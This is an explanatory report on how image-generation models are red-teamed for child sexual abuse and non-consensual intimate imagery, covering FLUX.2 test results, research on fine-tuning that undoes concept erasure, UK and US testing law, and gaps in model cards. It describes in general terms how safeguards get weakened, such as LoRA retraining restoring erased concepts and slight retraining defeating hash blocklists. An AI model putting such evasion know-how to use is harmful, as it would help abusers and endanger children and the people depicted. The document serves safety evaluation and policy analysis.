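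Human labelers classified the results. For potential NCII, they considered factors such as whether the image showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. They could identify the person from the prompt, the uploaded photograph or general knowledge, as with a celebrity. For potential CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the image and other sexual or abusive features.

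The labelers also recorded how the model avoided a violation, such as by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. These notes are useful for further training because some of these responses are safer than others. Ignoring the prompt avoids the subject, but a model that draws the scene and covers part of it may fail if a user asks for a slightly different view.

Black Forest Labs reports that its safety training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. It also reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance developed or funded. The [klein] models, which the company expected people to run most widely on their own computers, had the fewest.

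After the tests, the company released FLUX.2 [dev] and the two 9-billion-parameter [klein] models under a non-commercial licence. It released the two 4-billion-parameter models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use and alter the software for almost any purpose, including commercially. Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to run a safety filter, so those two models rely more on the safety training built into their weights.

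Black Forest Labs' model card *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes a cycle of outside testing and retraining like the one for FLUX.2 [dev]. This is good evidence that the testing changed the product, but weaker evidence that a bad result would have stopped the release, because the company has not published the failure rate at which it would have held a model back.

### Ten times fewer than what?

Black Forest Labs published a chart of each model's rate of violating images relative to the worst model in the comparison, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, but did not publish the absolute rates. If Hunyuan Image produced a violating image for 60% of prompts, a model with a tenth of its rate would produce 60 per 1,000 prompts. If Hunyuan Image's rate were 2%, the other model would produce two. The chart would look the same in both cases, but most people would feel very differently about releasing the model.

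The reduction during training, which ranges from 77% to 98%, has the same problem. At the low end, 23 of every 100 vulnerabilities remain, more than ten times as many as the two that remain at the high end. Without the starting rate, readers cannot use either percentage to work out how many violating images the released model makes.

It is also unclear whether Black Forest Labs ran about 3,800 prompts on each model or about 3,800 in total. If the total was 3,800, an even split across ten models would mean 380 prompts per model. A model with no failures in 380 unrelated attempts could still have a true failure rate of almost 0.8%, compared with about 0.08% for a model with no failures in 3,800.

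The attacks also differed between models. Testers used both text and image attacks on models that could handle both, but only one kind on the rest. Attacks based on an uploaded photograph may succeed more often than text attacks. If so, FLUX.2 was at a disadvantage because it was tested with both.

A more serious problem is that Black Forest Labs used Cinder's findings on earlier FLUX.2 checkpoints to train the model further. It later had Cinder run the same evaluation on competing models, whose developers had no such opportunity. Part of FLUX.2's advantage may therefore come from training against Cinder's style of attack. Cinder could have checked this by keeping some types of attack secret until the final test, but Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether Cinder did.

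The strong result for the [klein] models also has two possible explanations. Their safety training may have worked better, or the smaller models may have been worse at carrying out complicated requests. Which explanation is right matters for the next release, because that model may be more capable.

Despite these weaknesses, FLUX.2, as published, was probably considerably harder to misuse for CSAM and NCII than most of its open-weight competitors. Differences in labelling or luck could easily produce a 20% gap between equally resistant models, but they would have to be extreme to produce a tenfold one. The published comparison covers only CSAM and NCII, so the result doesn't extend to fake news photographs, extremist propaganda or gore.

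Black Forest Labs used the comparison to judge marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people can already do. If abusers can already download Hunyuan Image 3.0, a new model that resists abuse better may give them little extra help. This argument has some merit, but it sets the standard by the weakest competitor and leaves out image quality. Black Forest Labs says its models rank among the most capable, and a more convincing fake may do more damage to the person it depicts.

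The company adds that further tests with Cinder suggested standard moderation could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. Moderation helps only if the business or user keeps the filters on.

### What the competitors have published

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance do not appear to have published failure rates from red teaming Hunyuan Image, Qwen-Image or Seedream. They may have tested these models thoroughly and kept the results private. Without published figures, outsiders can't check Black Forest Labs' comparison against the three companies' own results or tell whether the companies dispute it.

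ByteDance offers Seedream as a hosted model, so Cinder's open-weight comparison probably did not include it. Ma and colleagues tested Seedream 4.5 with whatever filters ByteDance had in place, so the brittleness they found can't be compared with the relative rates for downloadable models.

Black Forest Labs looks best partly because it published something. Reporting an imperfect test exposes a company to criticism that it could avoid by publishing nothing. FLUX.2 seems to have moderately good evidence behind it, while its main competitors have little public evidence of any kind.

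### Users are supposed to change open-weight models

Cinder tested the models as Black Forest Labs released them, but many people use altered versions. One way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of images, usually to teach the model a style, a product or a face. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a layer with 3,072 × 3,072 weights (about 9.4 million), a LoRA of rank 8 has only about 49,000, roughly 0.5% as many, so the resulting file is small enough to share easily.

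At one point, the Hugging Face page for FLUX.2 [dev] listed 16 adapters and 19 fine-tuned versions. ComfyUI Wiki's *Flux2-Klein-9B-True-V2* (2026) reports that one community version of the 9-billion-parameter [klein] model had over 187,000 downloads. Its creator had retrained the whole model twice to make its pictures more realistic. Cinder's test of the original model can't show whether this retraining weakened the safety training, though there is no reason to think the creator intended that.

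Black Forest Labs encourages people to adapt its models. In October, it announced an open-weight model with a base version meant for fine-tuning (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). In December, it offered companies licensed weights that they could fine-tune on their own data, with help from its engineers (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). The published Cinder results cover FLUX.2, not these newer models.

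The FLUX.2 evaluation didn't directly measure resistance to such changes, but Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. It also says that sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai are getting better at removing abusive LoRAs.

The first part of that argument is plausible, because a model trained on little pornography should need more examples to learn to draw it well. But one skilled person can do that work and share the resulting file, so later attackers may face no barrier at all. The company then depends on websites to stop the file from spreading, and Civitai's ban on models of real people failed to stop those models from spreading.

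### Does safety training survive fine-tuning?

Independent experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens safety training, even when the new images are unrelated to the forbidden subject. Most of these experiments use concept erasure, which changes a trained model to stop it drawing a particular subject, such as nudity or guns. Researchers erase the concept, fine-tune the model on harmless pictures and then test whether the model draws it again.

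*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning undoes the erasure of unsafe content from FLUX.1 [schnell], an older open-weight model from Black Forest Labs. The researchers generated images from 50 prompts that an existing benchmark had labelled unsafe and asked people to judge them. The original model produced 11 unsafe images. Erasure cut the number to three, but fine-tuning raised it to seven, undoing half of the improvement.

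Four extra images are weak evidence on their own, because the change would not be statistically significant even if all four switched from acceptable to unsafe and none went the other way. The paper also reports that 12 of the 43 images judged safe after erasure changed label after fine-tuning, but this is inconsistent with its totals. If 12 had left the safe group, at most 38 of the 50 images could have been safe after fine-tuning, but the paper reports 40.

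The same team got a larger effect with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Erasure reduced the number of unsafe images from 10 to 2, and LoRA training on anime pictures then raised it to 11. Harmless fine-tuning also affected a second safeguard, the model's built-in filter, which replaces some images with black squares. After the team retrained the whole model, the number of black squares fell from seven to none.

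Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, ran a broader comparison on Stable Diffusion. They erased the concept of a gun with several methods and then fine-tuned each model on four reference images of a dog. They tested fine-tuning with LoRA and with DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, two common ways to teach a model a new subject. The table shows how often an automated attack then produced an image of a gun.

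| Erasure method | No fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 51% | 60% | 46% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 48% | 40% | 38% |
| UCE | 36% | 48% | 42% | 56% |
| ResAlign | 36% | 56% | 36% | 34% |
| SHACE | 10% | 16% | 18% | 22% |

Before fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 10% of the time against both Co-Erasing and SHACE. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, it worked three times as often on Co-Erasing. A developer that tested only the released version could not have chosen between them on this measure. Fine-tuning did not always make attacks more successful, however. ResAlign's results barely changed under two of the three fine-tuning methods, and the success rate of a different attack on ESD fell from 47% to 24% after DreamBooth.

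SHACE, the team's own method, is based on the observation that some attention heads, the parts of the network that connect words to areas of the picture, change little during fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned a model with an erased concept, those heads also tended to drift back toward their original behaviour. SHACE therefore leaves 30 of the most stable heads unchanged and erases the concept by making changes elsewhere. On a simpler measure of attack success, the rate after DreamBooth fine-tuning was 6% with this protection and 34% without it.

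Li and colleagues don't guarantee that their method will stop someone who deliberately trains the erased concept back in. It mainly protects against accidents, such as a shop training a model on its products and unknowingly weakening the safeguards. Such accidents are a real problem, but they aren't people's main worry about NCII.

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared 11 safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the choice of method also mattered. They fine-tuned each model on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs, then used software to check for harmful images. Image quality improved after fine-tuning for every method, so someone who looked only at ordinary images would have thought the training had gone well.

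Their robustness scores need some care. The formula in the paper is

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in harmful output after fine-tuning. A model that didn't change at all would score 0.5. One method had a safety score of 0.998 before fine-tuning, so its output could hardly become any safer. If both scores came from the same prompts, the formula would allow it a robustness of no more than about 0.55, but the paper reports 0.726. The researchers themselves recommend relying on the rankings more than on the size of the scores, and that seems wise.

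Of the two erasure methods the researchers compared on FLUX, UCE kept its protection better than ESD in every setting. For both methods, training on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi weakened the protection more than training on art and medical scans. Developers that test safeguards only in English could easily miss this.

LoRA often damages safeguards less than retraining the whole model does, but not reliably. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it did less damage for six of the 11 methods, more for four and the same for one. Larger LoRAs did more damage than smaller ones for every method the team tested at several sizes. A developer can't assume safeguards will survive just because most users make small changes.

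None of these experiments tested the safety training that Black Forest Labs built into FLUX.2. Erasure removes a concept that the model has already learned, whereas Black Forest Labs also kept much sexual material out of the training data, so its safeguards could last longer. Given this research, it would be unsafe to assume so without a test, especially since four images were enough to weaken some of the other methods.

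### How a developer could test this

A developer could fine-tune the version it plans to release on 10, 100 and 1,000 images, using both LoRA and full retraining, and repeat the original attacks after each run. Some runs would use harmless images to measure accidental damage. In others, testers would deliberately try to restore a forbidden ability, using lawful substitutes for any material they are not allowed to possess or create. The developer could then report how much data and computing time an attacker needed to reach a given failure rate, which would measure the barrier that Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to create.

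Running the same tests on Hunyuan Image and Qwen-Image would show whether FLUX.2 keeps its tenfold advantage after a few hours of training. FLUX.2 might lose most of that advantage, or the gap might grow if the competitors' safeguards are more fragile.

Companies that fine-tune a model for their own products can also repair some of the damage. Alam and colleagues repeated the original safety training after fine-tuning and recovered 86% of the earlier safety level with the most robust of three methods, but only 60% with the least robust. The experiment was small, and a company can repeat the training only if it has access to the developer's method. For example, a shop that fine-tunes FLUX.2 [klein] on images of a new range of shoes has the weights, but not the prompts or training data that Black Forest Labs used to make them safer.

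## How can a model be tested for child abuse imagery when making such images is a crime?

Testers usually check whether a model can make a forbidden image by trying to make one. If the image is child sexual abuse material, a successful test may be a crime, even if the tester wanted to make the model safer. Most developers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as what the training data contained, whether the model combines lawful subjects in new ways, and how well filters recognise known abuse images. Britain has passed a law that could let authorised testers check directly, but the United States has no equivalent federal protection.

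Testers face other difficulties besides prosecution. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that researchers have no standard set of abuse images for comparing safeguards, because they can't lawfully hold one. People who review such images also risk trauma. These problems probably help explain why published results on CSAM, such as those for FLUX, are so rare.

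### Britain's testing defence

In November 2025, the British government announced an amendment to let approved organisations test AI models for child sexual abuse material. It became section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The section has been in force since 29 June, but it gives testers no defence until ministers make regulations under it. Those regulations can give a defence to testers whom the Secretary of State has authorised.

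In August 2026, the published text of the Act showed no regulations under section 111 and no authorised tester, and neither did the government's May 2026 factsheet. Section 111 does not protect a company without an authorisation, so a developer that read only the commencement date could make the serious mistake of assuming it was protected.

The power covers testing whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as police might suspect of a model found on an offender's computer. It also covers testing whether people could use a technology that way, which would include testing an ordinary image editor before its release.

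Section 112 lists the offences for which ministers can provide a defence. They include making, possessing and sharing indecent images of children, and possessing extreme pornography, which includes explicit images of life-threatening violence. For England and Wales, the list also includes creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent, so the defence could cover testing for NCII. The Northern Ireland list has no such offence. Section 112 also lists sending indecent material over a public network, which matters because testers reach most hosted models through the internet.

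The list also includes a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a model or other tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The government says that offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The offence was not yet in force in August. Once it is, anyone studying such a model will need a defence for having the model as well as for the images it makes.

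A tester charged with possessing one of these models could instead try to prove that they were acting to prevent or investigate crime, which is a separate defence to the new offence. But they would have to persuade a court after being charged, whereas a tester with an authorisation would know beforehand what they were allowed to do.

The list covers adapting a model as well as possessing one, so the regulations could let authorised testers retrain open-weight models as an offender might, without relying on lawful substitutes. But ministers could forbid retraining through the conditions they attach to an authorisation. The Act lets them vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover costs, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. High fees could shut out universities and small charities. Section 111 doesn't require testers to publish anything, so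 the public may never see the results.

The rules for adult images have a gap. Since 29 June, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people, but section 112's list doesn't include this offence. Ministers can add it by regulation. A tester who only runs an existing model probably doesn't need protection from this offence, but one who retrains a model to see whether it can undress people might.

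That offence also gives some companies a reason to test. A company charged with it can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown, and records of thorough testing would help. But the offence applies only if a reasonable person would think the company had made or supplied the tool for that use, so many general-purpose image models may fall outside it.

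### Should developers have to test?

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the amendment in November 2025 but argued that developers should have a duty to use the new provision. If testing is optional, a company that fears what it might find can choose not to test, and the companies that volunteer are likely to be those that already take the problem seriously.

Ministers kept the scheme voluntary. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary when the government announced it, argued that letting trusted organisations examine models would build child safety in from the start. That is a good reason to permit testing, but it doesn't address the NSPCC's point about companies that decline. The government's factsheet is similarly permissive toward developers. It describes the defence as a way to let relevant organisations hold and test these models, and promises that the image-generator offence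 will not criminalise AI developers because it targets people who optimise models for abuse.

There are practical reasons not to start with a legal duty to test. Until ministers authorise enough testers, a company ordered to test might have no lawful way to comply. If every developer had to do its own testing, many more people would also have to handle illegal images. And a British duty would be hard to enforce against someone abroad who publishes open weights and does no business in Britain.

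As a compromise, Kale and colleagues recommend that governments require child-safety risk assessments before developers deploy AI systems, and separately create secure routes for vetted institutions to test what models can generate. A required assessment could rest on indirect evidence at first, with direct tests reserved for models that seem risky. That would address much of the NSPCC's objection without exposing every start-up to the legal risks of direct testing. It would still need a regulator able to tell a serious assessment from a perfunctory one.

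### What American law allows

Kale and colleagues summarise who can do what, mainly under US law. "Hotlines" are organisations, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), that receive reports of abuse images.

| | General public | AI developers | Hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
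| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Developers can compare images with hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and must by law report and preserve any they find. In some cases, they may also be able to train a detector on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an image, made from CSAM found on their own services. They are not allowed to deliberately prompt a model to make CSAM. Neither is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though it lawfully holds abuse images. Police are allowed to, but Kale and colleagues warn that police may lack the money or technical skill to assess image models.

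Testing a model for child abuse imagery may be illegal even if the child in the picture doesn't exist. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. Congress then passed a narrower law covering such material when it also meets the legal standard for obscenity. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes a case under that law, *United States v. Anderegg*, in which prosecutors charged a man who had used Stable Diffusion to generate images of fictional minors. In 2025, a federal court in Wisconsin allowed the charge of producing the images to go ahead. A red teamer whose test succeeds also produces such images, and the law doesn't clearly separate the two cases, even though the tester has a far better motive than the defendant was accused of having.

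Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their models responsibly. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* sets out the proposal. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn compares the problem to the one security researchers faced until 2022, when the Justice Department adopted protections for people who probe computer systems in good faith. For CSAM, she wants an act of Congress. A law would be more dependable than a prosecution policy because a later administration could withdraw the policy. Companies would also need to know whether state prosecutors had to respect such a policy.

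A safe harbour for testing would be difficult to draft, because offenders could exploit one open to anyone who claims to be testing, while one limited to large companies would exclude the academics most likely to publish unfavourable results. Britain's authorisation system is slower but better at keeping offenders out, because ministers can vet people before they begin.

Legal protection wouldn't make a careless company take safety seriously, either. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI, the developer of Grok, has much interest in making its model safer. With a safe harbour, such companies could at least no longer use the legal risk as an excuse for not testing.

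Two bills in Congress address related problems. Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI* describes a bill by John Cornyn and Andy Kim that aims to remove CSAM from training data. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of approved cloud companies that store abuse images for law enforcement agencies. It had reached the House of Representatives by 21 May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The act shows that Congress is willing to consider narrow exceptions, but it would not protect a company that prompts its own image model to see what comes out. In July 2026, Kale and colleagues were still calling on policymakers to create a way for vetted institutions to test models directly.

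### Why clean training data isn't enough

Developers can lawfully control a model's training data. They can remove known CSAM by matching hashes, avoid websites that host it, and run classifiers to find previously unidentified material. This work matters regardless of what the model might generate, because nobody should train a product on records of a child's abuse.

Keeping abuse images out of the training data can't guarantee that a model is safe, because image models combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless subjects. They trained diffusion models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. Given enough training images, the models could draw blonde people wearing glasses. A model that has learned about children and about adult pornography might combine those too, even if it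 was never trained on an abuse image.

One way to try to prevent a model from generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is to remove images of children from any training dataset that contains adult sexual content. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They compared more than 20 automatic methods of detecting children, then trained image models from scratch on filtered versions of two public datasets. They used images of "a child wearing glasses" as a substitute for CSAM because researchers can lawfully generate and check them.

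The filtering helped, but not enough. Children generated by the filtered models looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so where an unfiltered model would have generated a six-year-old, a filtered one could still generate a twelve-year-old. Kale and colleagues add that models in this study could generate children in glasses even after 94% of the images of children were removed.

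A percentage is a poor way to judge such a filter, because what matters is how many images remain. Suppose a model needs T images of a subject to learn to draw it, and the unfiltered dataset contains N of them. The filter has to catch more than

1 − T/N

of those images. If T were 10,000, a dataset with a million images of children would need a filter that caught over 99%. With 100 million images, it would need to catch over 99.99%, and a filter that caught 99.9% would leave 100,000 behind. The real threshold probably isn't a fixed number, since a rare subject may be harder to learn from a larger dataset. But a filter that works on a small research dataset could easily fail on a commercial one.

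Removing adult sexual content is usually more practical than removing images of children, because people have many good reasons to ask an image model for a picture of a child, and most products don't need to generate nudity. Medical and educational pictures complicate this, since some of them need to show nudity.

### Testing the parts separately

Kale and colleagues report that developers who do test for this risk use "proxy concepts", lawful subjects that stand in for the unlawful one. Others avoid such testing entirely. A tester can check whether a model draws adult nudity and, separately, whether it draws children in everyday scenes, never combining the two.

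A model that can't draw nudity at all is unlikely to produce CSAM as released, so failure on that part of the test is reassuring. A model that succeeds on both parts might combine them freely, or its safety training might block that combination very well. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases. This is a problem for developers of more permissive models, who would be trying to achieve the second.

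A test that uses a stand-in can overstate or understate the risk. Glasses are a small object that appears on people of all ages, so a model may add them to a child's face more readily than it would combine the forbidden subjects. The glasses test would then overstate the risk. It could also understate the risk, because offenders try again, share what works and retrain open-weight models, and a few rounds of ordinary prompting with a harmless subject would miss all of that.

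Developers can test their prompt filters more directly by disconnecting the image generator and sending the filter written requests. This produces no images and shows the developer which requests would have got through. The method is limited because testers may not know how offenders write, and Kale and colleagues suggest that companies share real examples through trusted organisations. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, calls for tests that stay within the law and reflect how bad actors behave. These two aims conflict more for CSAM than for almost any other kind of harm.

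Researchers also hope to inspect models without making finished pictures. They could check a diffusion model's output before it has removed all the noise, or look for the parts of the network that combine two subjects. Kale and colleagues describe the second approach as unexplored for CSAM. Even finding a suitable model to study could expose a researcher to legal risk.

### Testing the detector instead

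A detector is much easier to test lawfully than a generator, because it only has to recognise existing images, so nobody needs to create new ones. NCMEC holds abuse images from past cases and can give other organisations limited, secure access to them for building detection tools.

OpenAI worked with NCMEC in this way on a CSAM image classifier, announced on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier estimates whether a previously unidentified image is CSAM and gives a separate signal for whether it may be AI-generated. The second signal could help police, who need to know whether a picture shows a real child in danger.

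Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number that showed abuse, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 250 showed abuse, its precision was 25%. The new tool would flag 520 images, including about the same 250, for a precision of 48%. Precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, whatever the old tool's precision was. At most about 52% of the old tool's flags can have been correct, since the new tool's precision can't exceed 100%. Halving the number of images that people must review is a benefit because each one may be traumatic.

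The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. If two detectors each find 250 abusive images in the same uploads, they have the same recall, but the uploads could contain 280 such images or 600. To measure recall on real uploads, people would have to review a sample of the images that neither tool flagged.

NCMEC's past cases allow a better estimate because reviewers already know which images show abuse. OpenAI's results for different racial groups, including the much lower recall for images tagged as showing Black people, come from labelled images of this kind. These results imply that recall for the groups combined was between 61.3% and 90.3%.

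The gap looks worse when counted in missed images. Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 tagged as Black, two and a half to four times as many as the 97 to 155 it would miss in each other group. If a developer used the classifier alone to clean training data, abuse images of Black children would be the most likely to remain. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also warn that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are only a clue to what causes the classifier's errors.

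Early users reported encouraging results, but each measured something different. Reviewers at fal, which hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Some of the other 28% could have been abuse images that were already known. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier's accuracy. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure is the classifier's recall, which doesn't measure false alarms.

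Rodriguez and colleagues praise the card for detailing the trade-off between precision and recall and explaining how a lack of common standards and the sensitivity of the data limit the results. The images come from third parties, so a detector trained on another collection, such as Britain's police database, would probably perform differently. Competing detectors have no published cards, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI's is the most biased just because OpenAI reported its bias.

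Approved organisations can use the classifier for free. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The condition is sensible, but it will exclude many of the hobbyists who retrain and share open-weight models. Even a perfect detector would only show which abusive images a service had caught, not how readily a developer's model made them.

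### What companies reported to Thorn

In 2024, several AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to Safety by Design, a set of child-safety principles drawn up by the American non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The principles cover a model's development, release and maintenance.

According to Kale and colleagues' summary of the companies' reports, companies described measures such as avoiding certain websites when collecting training data, directing people who seek abuse images to sources of help, and setting child-safety policies for each service. They also reported working with child-protection organisations and keeping their detection tools up to date. Red teaming was less common on platforms that host models made by other people, even though offenders often start from models they can download and alter.

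Some of those platforms block uploads by comparing each model file with a list of hashes from models known to produce CSAM. This stops exact copies without anyone having to run the model. But changing a single number in the file changes an ordinary cryptographic hash, so an offender can retrain the model very slightly and upload it again. Compiling the list is also risky, because investigators may have to visit abuse sites to find the models.

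A company can carry out all these measures without knowing its model's failure rate. Thorn is also a supplier to one of the companies whose progress it follows, so it isn't a detached auditor. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes how the company uses Thorn's hash library and classifier to check user uploads.

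## What do developers publish, and what do they leave out?

Google's image-model cards show which model people prefer for editing text or drawing infographics, but not how often the safeguards miss a harmful image. OpenAI publishes safety rates but no capability scores. When Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev], it published the size of its final outside test but no failure rate.

### What each card contains

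In the table below, the columns after "Capability scores" cover only safety. An absolute rate is the share of test prompts or images that ended in a violation, rather than a change from an earlier model or a comparison with a competitor.

| Model | Card published | Capability scores | Absolute safety rates | Test size | Outside testers named | Results by category | Stated residual risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
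| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | No | Yes, with counts | 3,112 prompts | No | No | Only as a miss rate |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | No | Yes, as percentages | Not stated | No | Yes | Only as a miss rate |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, 3.1 Flash Image and 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | November 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 | Yes | No | Not stated | No | No | No |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | No | No | About 2,800 prompts | No | No | Mentioned but not described |

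Black Forest Labs (2026) released relative figures from the outside tests of FLUX.2 in February 2026, about three months after people could first download [dev]. On release day, someone deciding whether to use the model had only the company's statement that it showed "high resilience".

Residual risk gets the least attention in all of these cards. In the FLUX.2 [dev] card, Black Forest Labs lists measures to address residual risks without describing the risks. One measure is that the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or review images by hand. The model's page has shown more than 223,000 downloads in a single month. Many are probably repeat downloads, but the total is still far more than a small company could check. In the card, the company doesn't say how many deployers it has contacted or how many of them had filters in place.

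### 270 ratings and no safety figure

Google says each card provides essential information, including "safety performance". The three image cards contain 270 preference ratings, each with a margin of error, but no safety figures, such as an absolute rate, a change from an earlier model or a count of adversarial prompts.

Google DeepMind instead describes its process in the February card, listing automated and human evaluations during and after training, red teaming by specialist teams, and a review before release. It also lists "Trust Assurance Evaluations" by people outside the model development team. Those evaluators may well be Google employees, since the card names no other organisation. The list is evidence that Google tested the model, but it includes no results, so readers can't tell whether the model failed one adversarial prompt in ten or one in ten thousand.

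The safety sections also barely change between cards. All three list the same six policy areas, which are Google's standard ones for generative AI: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The list has no entry for fake photographs of real people or for harmful edits to uploaded pictures, although the entries for harassment and sexual content would cover some of those cases. All three cards also give the same mitigations, such as dataset filtering and safety filters in the product.

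To learn more, a reader has to open two other documents. The February card refers readers six times, including for content safety, to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the underlying model. For severe risks such as biological weapons, Google relies on its assessment of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's argument about severe risks is also stronger for some models than for others. In February, it said that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image was unlikely to reach any critical capability level because it would probably perform similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached one. This is convincing only if Pro was well below the critical level. If the level were a score of 70 and Pro had scored 68, a "similar" model could score 71. Google DeepMind's June argument for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image was better because it found that model to be less capable than Pro. Neither model card describes the assessments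 behind these comparisons.

Even the capability scores have gaps. In November, Google DeepMind published ratings for text rendering and for a regression set of popular uses. The February and June model cards say Google tested both but give no ratings. Both cards recommend the models for rendering text in several languages, so the missing text rating matters to anyone making posters for more than one country.

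Google's cards include more information about competitors. The June card gives scores for models from OpenAI, xAI, ByteDance, Tencent and Black Forest Labs. Tencent's Hunyuan v3 came last in general text-to-image generation, with 804 points, but first in stylization, with 1067. Google could also run its adversarial prompts on these models and publish the results, although the other companies would have good reason to dispute them.

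### What each kind of safety figure would tell a reader

If Google did add safety figures, their form would determine what readers could do with them.

An absolute failure rate, the share of test prompts on which a model fails, depends heavily on how hard the prompts are. Suppose a model fails on 5% of well-disguised prompts and 0.1% of blunt ones. Its failure rate would be 2.55% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 0.59% if only a tenth of the prompts were well disguised. A developer that writes harder tests would therefore look worse than a less careful competitor, unless both described their prompts.

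The change in failure rate from an earlier model shows whether an upgrade made things better or worse. If both models are tested on the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty don't skew the comparison, but the change alone doesn't show how often either model fails. A "2% reduction" can also be ambiguous, because if the old model failed 10% of the time, the new one could fail 8% or 9.8% of the time.

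Readers can't safely combine a series of such changes either, because Google says it updates its sets of test queries. If three releases in a row were each reported to have half as many violations as the last, the newest model wouldn't necessarily fail an eighth as often as the original, since each halving could refer to a different test.

A comparison with competitors, like the one Black Forest Labs published for FLUX.2, helps people choose between models but not decide whether to use any of them.

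The most useful reporting format gives absolute rates for the new model and its predecessor on the same prompts, as OpenAI did for Images 2.5. Readers can see both rates and calculate the change, but they still can't compare the results with another company's.

### What OpenAI added and removed

OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5 is better than its April card for Images 2.0 in several ways. OpenAI added results for nine categories of harm, a comparison with the previous model, tests of statistical significance, a short section on the evaluation's limits and a brief description of the training data.

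But the September card leaves out the number of images, the recall of each layer of filters, separate results for thinking mode, and an explanation of how the automatic grader produced its verdicts, all of which OpenAI gave in April. The September card is therefore less useful than the April card for finding out which safeguard fails, though it is more useful for finding out what kind of harm gets through, and OpenAI could have covered both by adding one more table.

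The new categories also include no separate one for deepfakes, the risk that OpenAI emphasised most. In both cards, the company names more convincing deepfakes as the new safety challenge. In September, it put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in the "Other" category, along with religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and requests based on images. If the estimates of prompt numbers above are right, "Other" accounts for about 29% of the prompts and 15 of the 34 unsafe images from Sunburst, the better of the two versions. Any number of those 15 could be deepfakes. A separate row for real people would have been more informative than the one for extremism, which probably covers only 39 prompts.

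Both cards also omit the results of the several sets of evaluations that OpenAI says it runs for high-risk categories involving minors.

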